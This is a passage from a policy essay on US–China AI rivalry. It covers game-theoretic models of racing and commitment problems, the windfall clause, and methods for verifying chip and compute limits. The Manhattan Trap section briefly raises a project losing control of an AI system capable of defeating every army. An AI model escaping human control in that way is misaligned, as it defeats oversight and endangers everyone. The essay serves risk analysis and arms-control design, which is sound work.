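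δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is what a war would cost it and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next period matters compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is only a hundredth of c, so a modest shift in power can be enough. Governments that care more about the future have more reason to fight, because the bad years ahead count for more.

The declining state in this model "fears the peace it will have to accept" rather than an attack. Fearon's example is the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. The two states in the model also understand each other's motives, so a leader cannot solve the problem by explaining that it means well. A follower might believe the leader and still expect a later government there to use whatever power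 it had.

Fearon also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is a sweeping judgement about a time before nuclear weapons. A looming shift in power doesn't always lead to war, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, which is one reason to worry about AI that improves very quickly.

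He also argues that countries can bargain over a prize that seems impossible to share. If only one of two countries could control the first superintelligence, they could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off for avoiding the war. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result.

Better information doesn't necessarily help either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. This weakens Kreps's case that openness about AI will calm rivals. Openness would prevent some false alarms, but it could also convince a follower that its rival really was about to dominate it.

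### An illustrative example

Suppose a leader and a follower have to divide something worth 100 today and 1,000 tomorrow, after AI has made the world much richer. The numbers are illustrative. In a conflict, which could be war or sabotage, each side loses 20 and the winner takes everything from then on. The follower's chance of winning today is 0.45, so conflict now is worth 0.45 × 1,100 − 20 = 475 to the follower and 0.55 × 1,100 − 20 = 585 to the leader.

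If they stay at peace, the leader becomes dominant and the follower's chance of winning falls to 0.05. Fighting would then be worth only 0.05 × 1,000 − 20 = 30 to the follower, so the leader will give it 30 and keep the other 970. The leader could promise more today, but the follower would have no reason to believe it. Even if the leader hands over all of today's 100, the follower can expect only 130 from peace, so it fights.

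| Outcome | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict today | 475 | 585 |
| Peace without enforcement | 130 | 970 |
| Enforceable 45:55 split | 495 | 605 |

The leader would like the unenforced peace best, but the follower won't wait for it. The leader therefore ends up with 585, when a binding agreement would have given it 605. A dominant actor can't make a believable promise, and here that hurts the leader as well as the follower.

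On Powell's account, the leader could promise slightly more, up to the point at which it would rather fight than keep its promise. It could secure 930 by fighting tomorrow, which leaves 70 for the follower. That brings the total to 170, still far below 475. In terms of Powell's condition, what the leader could get by fighting rises by 345 between today and tomorrow, while peace avoids a loss of only 40.

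The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the follower's chance fell only to about 0.4, it could wait, because its threat would still protect most of its share. And if each side lost 400 in a conflict instead of 20, the follower would accept the unenforced peace, since it would have 95 after fighting and could have 100 without fighting.

A nuclear war would destroy at least that much, so a dominant leader might get its way even if the follower believed none of its promises. This is probably the best argument that a lead strengthens a negotiator. But the follower would be submitting rather than agreeing, and it could still resist in ways short of war, such as covert sabotage or theft. And if Fearon is right that AGI could not defeat nuclear deterrence, the follower would never lose as much power as the example assumes, and the leader's promises would stay partly enforceable.

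### Keeping a leader to its word

States often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again, and the victim of a breach can retaliate. Fearon illustrates the exception with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of retaliation can't restrain them, because the victim would be dead. A follower would likewise be largely unable to retaliate against a dominant rival, so its last chance to act would come before the rival became dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

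The follower has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting tomorrow rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight today. Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction" can be seen as an attempt to make such a commitment possible. Because the follower can reach the leader's data centres, it can threaten to destroy them even if its own AI is worse. The threat lasts only as long as the leader can neither defend those data centres nor do without them, and a much more capable AI might help it do either.

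Slowing AI development should also make promises more believable. Powell's condition concerns how far power shifts in one period, and a limit on the pace of development makes each shift smaller, so the follower has time to respond before the next one. An agreement to go slowly would remove part of the reason for distrusting it. But it would not protect the follower's share, because if the leader still gained power every year, the follower might peacefully concede a little more each time until it had almost nothing left.

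The problem is easier to solve when only the follower has to keep a promise over time. For example, the United States could pay China in advance for a commitment not to release dangerous open models. An American lead would then help enforce the commitment, and China would not have to trust the United States for long. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence would be much harder, because the leader would have to keep nearly all of its promises after it had become dominant.

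### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

When two sides are near parity, neither knows which of them will need the protection of a fair agreement. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a "veil of uncertainty" that makes it hard for people to predict how a rule will affect their interests over time. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, uses the idea to study how states create international institutions. He distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Negotiators behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are but can't tell which rule would suit them best in ten years.

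A cautious government that doesn't know whether it will end up ahead or behind will prefer a rule it could live with even as the loser. The more general a rule is and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to predict who will lose from it. Everyone can see who would lose from a ban on one American company's next model, but a rule that applied to every country for 20 years might eventually restrain either side.

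Work on environmental treaties offers some theoretical support for this. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* cites a 1998 result by Na and Shin that a veil of uncertainty can help such treaties succeed. But pollution does not usually give one signatory the power to ignore all the others, so the result is little evidence of whether an AI agreement would survive once the uncertainty was resolved.

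The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the veil has much influence on real constitutions. In a blog post, *Magna Carta Club*, he argues that most constitutional rules make existing political advantages permanent, and he cites the American constitution as support. His objection seems stronger for a treaty negotiated in 2026 than for one negotiated at parity, because the United States is already ahead and both governments can easily work out whom a freeze would favour.

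Negotiators know much less about the longer term. The leader might lose control of its AI, or the follower might benefit more from using AI in its factories. Negotiators might therefore find it easier to agree on how countries should treat each other after superintelligence than on how many chips each may have next year. But fair terms would not solve the commitment problem.

A long agreement may also take longer to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates bargaining over an agreement's terms from enforcing them later. If states expect to deal with each other for many years, enforcement becomes easier, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will be bound by them for longer. Fearon suggests that this could explain the early Cold War arms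 competition better than theories in which a long future simply makes cooperation more likely.

A longer term can make negotiators fairer when they can't tell whom the agreement will favour, but more stubborn when they can. A permanent freeze signed today would require China to accept second place for good, and Beijing would probably fight over every detail. A five-year agreement like Finke's would be easier to accept. But both sides would have less to lose by cheating in its final year, and it might only postpone the argument until the gap in power was larger.

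### Dominant states that bound themselves

Some powerful states have nevertheless accepted limits on their power. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry examines the settlements that followed the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victorious state can dominate the others, abandon them, or join them in institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. Ikenberry argues that restraint can be in the victor's interest because ruling by force uses up resources and the victor's advantage will probably fade. Institutions it sets up at the height of its power can keep serving its interests after it declines, and weaker states accept them because they get a voice in decisions and some protection against abuse.

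The United States did much of this after 1945. It helped create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and in 1949 it joined NATO, committing itself to defend Western Europe. Ikenberry thinks its allies could trust these commitments partly because American politics was open. Foreign governments could follow debates in Congress, lobby officials and see policy changes coming.

This is the best historical reason to think that a dominant country's promises can be credible, but Ikenberry's conditions may not hold for AI. A victor that expects to decline has a reason to secure good treatment for later. A country with superintelligence might expect its lead to grow, as in Alexander's example of two economies growing at different rates, and would then have no future weakness to guard against.

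A country that led in AI might also need other countries less. After 1945 the United States wanted European and Japanese markets, military bases and soldiers to help it contain the Soviet Union. If AI could do most of the work and much of the fighting, a leader would gain less from restraint, because its allies would have less to offer. The leader might not be open either, because governments would probably keep their most advanced AI projects secret. Even a democracy's allies might not see a change of policy coming. If China became dominant, its rivals would have still less access to its decisions.

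The American institutions after 1945 also bound the United States mainly to its friends. The Soviet Union stayed outside NATO, the IMF and the World Bank, and China's relationship with the United States today resembles the Soviet Union's more than Britain's or France's. Even the allies could not rely on every promise. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central part of the monetary system agreed in 1944, without consulting the allies.

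Ikenberry's argument therefore fits a modest lead better than lasting dominance. A government that expects its rival to catch up in five years has a good reason to trade some of its current advantage for rules that would still protect it afterwards. If the United States came to expect China to catch up that soon, it would have more reason to negotiate now than if it believed its lead was permanent.

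### Leverage that expires

Chip controls give the United States leverage only while China needs American chips. Suppose China wants 100 units of computing power and can make 10 itself. The United States can withhold up to 90. Once China can make 80, the United States can withhold only 20, no matter how good American chips have become.

China's need for chips may grow faster than its production, and American leverage would then increase before it declined. McGuire's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 imply this, and he could reasonably say that Washington would be foolish to use its best source of leverage before it peaked. But nobody knows when the peak will come, and the controls may bring it nearer by pushing China to make its own chips.

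The form of the offer affects how long the leverage lasts. Once the United States has delivered a chip, it can't take it back, and China has less reason to keep its side of the bargain unless the hardware allows remote deactivation, as Brundage suggests. If China instead rents computers in American data centres, the owner can end its access within hours. The two governments could also trade in instalments, with a month of computing power in return for a month of inspections. Neither would then have to trust the other for long, and the victim of a breach would lose about a month's worth of concessions. Instalments could work well for chips and inspections, but they cannot help with an advance that makes one side dominant in a single step.

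China can lose its leverage too. Its hold over rare earth minerals will weaken if other countries open enough mines and refineries, and its consent to a pause will lose its value if the United States stops worrying that China might overtake it. Each government has a reason to settle while its own leverage lasts and to delay if it thinks the other's will run out first. If both think so, they may both wait, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

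Leverage alone may not be enough to win consent. Young notes that the United States succeeded at one point in the ozone negotiations partly because scientific evidence against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was having a growing effect in Germany. This broke up Germany's common position with Britain and France. For AI, evidence that frightened Chinese leaders independently of American pressure could do more for an agreement than another year of export controls, and its effect would not end when China learned to make better chips.

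### The windfall clause

A company can also make a promise before it knows whether it will have to pay. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, meaning profits too big to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The money would go toward benefiting humanity broadly.

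A company can more easily afford to promise a share of a windfall before it knows whether it will earn one. Imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar windfall. If it pledges 20 percent, the expected cost is $2 billion, which it might accept in return for public goodwill or to attract idealistic employees. After the breakthrough, the same pledge costs $200 billion, and few boards would volunteer to sign it. The pledge therefore has to be binding before anyone knows which company will succeed.

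Companies can make more believable promises than governments, because a court can order a company to honour a contract. But an enormously rich company might move its profits to a subsidiary abroad or lobby for a change in the law. Companies can also change such promises long before any windfall arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the nonprofit received a large shareholding in exchange.

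Two governments that promised to share the gains of superintelligence would have the same reason to sign early, but no court could make the winner share them. Each would need to give the other collateral beforehand. Shares in each other's AI companies would be weak collateral, since a government can cancel them by passing a law. Data centres on the other country's territory would be better, because the winner would have to use force to get them back. But they would also give the follower some of the computing power that the leader had hoped to keep from it, so a leader confident of winning would probably refuse.

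## Why countries race even when both would gain from restraint

Two governments may race even though both would be better off holding back. Suppose two equally capable countries must each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Dominance is worth 100 to a country, parity 60, subordination 10 and catastrophe 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. A country that races alone becomes dominant unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of becoming dominant. These numbers are illustrative.

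If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80, and its rival 0.8 × 10 = 8. If both race, each can expect 0.6 × 55 = 33, where 55 is halfway between the values of dominance (100) and subordination (10).

A government therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. Racing gets it 80 instead of 57 if the rival holds back, and 33 instead of 8 if the rival races. So both race and get 33 each, when each could have had 57 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. Explaining the danger to the two governments won't help, because they already know the payoffs.

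An agreement can help if it makes cheating less rewarding. If the victim of a breach finds out early enough to join the race on equal terms, the cheat's expected payoff is only 33 instead of 80. Inspectors who caught about half of all breaches in time would then be enough to make cheating worse than complying.

### When the problem is trust

Racing alone may also be too dangerous to be tempting. If it carries a 43 percent risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.57 × 100 = 57, the same as mutual restraint. Above 43 percent, a government that trusts its rival to hold back will want to hold back too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each side mainly needs to be sure that the other will hold back.

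| Outcome for one country | Risk 20% if one races, 40% if both | Risk 50% if one races, 70% if both |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 57 | 57 |
| It races alone | 80 | 50 |
| Both race | 33 | 16.5 |
| It holds back alone | 8 | 5 |

Even with the higher risks, a government that expects its rival to race will race as well, because its payoff is 16.5 if it races and 5 if it holds back. It would need to be at least 62 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. It would hold back regardless of what its rival did only if a mutual race were more than 91 percent likely to end in catastrophe.

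Safety research can make a race more likely. If researchers cut the risk of racing alone from 50 to 30 percent, racing alone would be worth 70, and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar effect in a more elaborate model. In one of their examples, both rivals always use their most powerful technology if each use has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, they wait, or use a weaker and safer version if the follower catches up. A small improvement in safety can therefore increase the total danger, though a large enough one reduces it.

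### Close races and clear leads

This game has two equal countries, so it cannot show whether a lead makes a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that close races are more dangerous, at least when the competitors can see each other's strength. Each team in its model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins without a disaster. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

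Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would do so because a nearly 20 percent chance of success is better than nothing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, because the follower then couldn't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. This leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity still at 1, a lead of 0.9 would reduce the risk to 10 percent, and a tie would make disaster certain.

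The leader in the model uses its whole advantage for safety because it gets the same prize whether it wins narrowly or easily. A government that valued each extra month of lead for its own sake would be less careful, so this result supports McGuire's plan to widen the American lead less than it seems to.

Stafford and his co-authors reach a different answer because the countries in their model can wait. Each country's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In every period, it decides whether to use the technology now and, if so, how powerful a version to use. A version weaker than its best is safer because the country understands it better. A follower one step behind has only a version it barely understands. If that version has a decent chance of working and the follower badly wants to avoid losing, it will gamble. If the follower catches up, it can get the same power from technology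 it understands better, so the danger falls.

A gap between competitors is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower is capable. Otherwise, the follower waits, and a tie is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, but those slightly less far behind may see cheating as their only chance.

The two models differ over what catching up does for the follower. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower that catches up needs to cut safety less to threaten the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it also learns how to be careful. Both effects seem realistic. China is a capable follower that badly wants not to lose, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that in roughly this case a gap is more dangerous than a close race. A much longer American lead might persuade China to give up, but a somewhat longer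 one might make gambling with safety its best chance. None of these models lets the follower attack the leader, although a follower facing a permanent loss of power would have a reason to.

Stafford and his co-authors warn against using their result to justify helping one side catch up or pull ahead. Reducing enmity is safer, since more enmity never lowers the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader shares other technical knowledge if the follower gives up one dangerous technology. When the prize for being ahead is large, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. This may be because a leader that is barely ahead has little knowledge to offer, and one that is far ahead has little reason to fear the follower. A modest lead, though dangerous without a deal, might therefore be the best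 time for this kind of bargain.

### What rivals know about each other

Governments rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. In some versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, more information increases the danger. Suppose two teams each consider the other's win as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), and their capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the most either could gain by dropping its precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

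Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model, so the better performer doesn't always win. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small advantage matters in a race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 88 percent when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

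Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In one of the paper's examples, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the finish approaches and researchers learn what works. If so, openness should make a race safer early on but might make it more dangerous near the end.

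Two historical examples illustrate both effects. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. But the Soviet Union only boasted about its long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Convincing evidence of Soviet weakness might have slowed the Americans down. These examples do not test the model, since many other things influenced both decisions.

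The finding gives reason to doubt Kreps's hope that openness will calm rivals, but it applies less to a proposal such as Plan A, because countries in these models use what they learn only to decide how recklessly to compete. Under an agreement, they could also use it to check whether the other side was holding back.

### How the approach of AGI changes the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to a single comparison. Exactly one of two identical countries will build AGI. The first gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. A country that holds back while its rival speeds up has a chance x of finishing first, which is below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

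(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance problem if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains, on average, by speeding up while its rival holds back.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100 (A), finishing second is worth 10 (B), and the shared cost of racing is 12. If a country that holds back alone has a 20 percent chance of finishing first, its rival raises its own chance from 50 to 80 percent by speeding up. That gains the rival 0.3 × 90 = 27, which is more than 12, so both race. If the country that holds back still has a 40 percent chance, the rival gains only 0.1 × 90 = 9, and mutual restraint can last. Racing is therefore less tempting when speeding up does little to change who wins, for example because progress depends on chips that nobody can build quickly.

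The countries start level, so the report does not address whether a lead is safer, but the same comparison of gain and cost can be extended to unequal countries. If racing would raise a follower's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent, it would gain 9, which is less than the cost. If racing would raise that chance from 10 to 40 percent, the follower would gain 27 and would race. The size of the lead matters less than whether the follower could overturn it by racing.

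Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn something from AI every year until AGI arrives. If AGI is far off, those earnings matter more than the final prize. With the figures above, a country that races alone gains a net 27 − 12 = 15. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, steady development has to earn a country about 1.7 more per year than racing alone would to prevent a race. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 15 more. This is a good argument for an early agreement, since restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

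However, steady development may not pay better than racing, because a company that releases a stronger model sooner will often win customers from its rivals. If AGI is distant and each country can threaten to race permanently after a breach, restraint can hold as long as both earn more each year by holding back than by racing together. But the threat deters little if AGI might arrive before the other country can carry it out.

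### The Manhattan Trap

The assumptions behind the case for racing may also count against it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine proposals for an American superintelligence project modeled on the Manhattan Project. These proposals assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

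The most immediate danger is war, because China would have the same motive to attack an American project as it does under MAIM. China might hold back if it failed to see the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. It might also hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, though a project that size would be very hard to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, but only if the race were very close, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety. The argument is most persuasive on this last point, because the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety is also the lead most likely to provoke an attack.

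The United States might then lose control of the AI, since the fast progress needed for dominance leaves little time for safety. Losing control would be especially dangerous because the system could defeat every army. If the project kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that a non-negligible chance of any of these disasters is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. But the lone racer in the first game runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and still does better than by holding back. Assuming a decisive advantage raises both sides of RAND's comparison, because it makes racing more dangerous and winning more valuable. Katzke and Futerman do not establish whether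 the danger or the value rises more.

A better defence is their assumption that governments want security and do not value supremacy for its own sake. If dominance is worth no more to a country than secure parity, racing alone in the first game is worth only 0.8 × 60 = 48, less than the 57 from mutual restraint. The dilemma returns only if dominance is worth more than about 71. But parity also has to be secure. If a government expected its rival to break out later and so valued parity at 40, mutual restraint would be worth 38, and even a purely defensive government would race.

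Katzke and Futerman also expect imperfect verification to be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A government then needs to be only about 11 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back. But elsewhere they imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. The trust an agreement needs therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

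The Manhattan Trap works best against people who want to race purely for safety's sake, because it shows that they can't assume a decisive advantage while ignoring the dangers that come with it. It is much less likely to persuade a government that wants to dominate, or leaders who would welcome the concentration of power at home.

### Pressures inside countries

These games mostly treat each country as one decision-maker, but companies within each country are competing too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams usually mean more danger. If enmity is 1, capability varies only as much as precautions do, and every team's capability is public, the risk of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. The rivalry can also be personal. Abraham and colleagues note that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race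 to AGI.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) treats companies and states as the same kind of player. In its model, cooperation lasts if sharing knowledge is valuable enough, audits are affordable and punishments are credible. But competition between companies is easier to solve in one respect, because a willing government can bind them all by law.

Investors add to the pressure because they can lose only what they put in. For example, a $1 billion investment might have a 10 percent chance of returning $50 billion and a 20 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. On average, the investors would get back $5 billion, while everyone else would lose $200 billion. A sensible investor might fund the project even after reading an accurate report on its dangers. Investors would care more about a disaster likely to kill them too, but only if they believed the danger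 was real and thought that withdrawing their own money would make a difference.

Armed forces may push for speed for reasons of their own. In 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. A service that wants more missiles has little reason to doubt such an estimate. Projects can also continue after their original purpose is gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

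A race could continue even if both presidents privately preferred restraint. A president who wanted to slow down would have to overcome opposition from companies, investors and generals who each had something to lose, and the rival government might doubt that the president could do it.

### Different beliefs about the risk

Governments that agree about the payoffs may still disagree about the danger. Suppose one government thinks racing alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and the other thinks it carries 50 percent, with the payoffs from the earlier table. The optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. The pessimistic one would like both to hold back, but it races too because it knows its rival will, and making it more pessimistic would have almost no effect.

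The same thing can happen among companies. Suppose five companies estimate the risk of racing alone at 10, 45, 50, 60 and 70 percent. The average is 47 percent, above the 43 percent at which holding back becomes a company's best choice if the others also hold back. But the company with the 10 percent estimate will race, and the others may feel they have to follow. The outcome therefore depends more on the most optimistic company's estimate than on the average, and that estimate may be low partly because the company wants to build the technology.

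Some governments may also care more about disasters than others. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that democracies care more, partly because they tend to try harder to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy racing against a less cautious rival becomes less careful itself.

Whether a government races depends partly on what it thinks the other government believes about the danger. Even if both privately concluded that racing alone carried a 50 percent risk, each would still race if it thought the other saw little danger. Evidence of danger that both examined together, such as the results of a joint test, could therefore do more to prevent a race than the same evidence found separately and kept secret.

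## Can restraint be verified, and can the means be ready in time?

An agreement discourages cheating only if the victim of a breach can find out in time to respond. For AI, inspectors would have to check how a rival uses a very large number of chips, without learning so much that the rival refuses to let them in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims about a country that inspectors would have to confirm:

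- It trained and used its declared AI models in the way it describes.
- Those models have the properties that the agreement requires.
- Its known data centres have no computing time left over for anything else.
- It has no hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will pick whichever claim is hardest to check, so inspectors who do three of these jobs very well and the fourth badly will probably miss the breach.

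Most proposals start with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, large clusters of hardware are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Nuclear weapons and AI both depend on a scarce material or component that few places can make. But bomb-grade uranium is physically different from reactor fuel, whereas the same chip can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

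### Declaring and counting chips

Each country would first declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.

New chips could instead report their own location. Each chip would answer signals from servers around the world. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replied within two thousandths of a second could be at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip would identify itself with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need chips with better protection against tampering.

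Neither method shows that a country has declared all its chips. Inspectors would have to compare its declaration with sales records, which are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the rest can be traced too, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

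Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Investigators can document only some of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total.

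Export controls have probably made an honest first count of chips less likely, because Chinese companies with smuggled ones have good reason to hide them. An agreement might need to offer an amnesty for chips that their owners declare by a certain date.

### Watching the factories

If inspectors also monitored production, they would know how many chips each country was adding. They would track every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Besides TSMC and ASML, they count only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

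They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex. Theft during transport is a more immediate worry, especially if a dangerous project comes to need fewer chips. If the tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would both inspect the factories. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls controlling the chip supply the easy part and notes that similar controls already exist. Export licences provide some control, but the smuggling figures show how many chips get past them. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies, which is what two rivals would most want to know.

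### Finding data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a 2,000-square-metre building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

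Electricity records become less useful in the same way. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate individually. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. But their estimates rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

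What counts as a large enough site depends on the agreement. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and 100 would reach it in under ten months. MIRI's draft therefore requires monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would reach the cap in about five years. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about eight years to reach. A higher cap is much easier to verify but permits much more capable AI.

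### Checking what the chips are doing

Most agreements would limit training but allow inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Inspectors would therefore have to tell the two apart inside a working data centre.

One approach resembles a financial audit. The owner of the computers keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample on other computers to check that the results match. If one declared job in a hundred were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false job 95 percent of the time. The owner must also show that the declared jobs leave too little computing time for a forbidden training run.

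Accounts of chip use may have to be very precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, while a run at MIRI's cap takes only about 700,000. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the data centre's time. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because sampling methods may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Their fairly hopeful conclusions therefore apply better to a high cap than to MIRI's.

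Inspectors also need evidence that the owner's records are genuine. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could provide it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside it is harder and would probably have to be phased in. The engineering company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that combines taps with repeated calculations, but the pilot covers only one rack of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record all of a cluster's traffic, but the design is only schematic so far.

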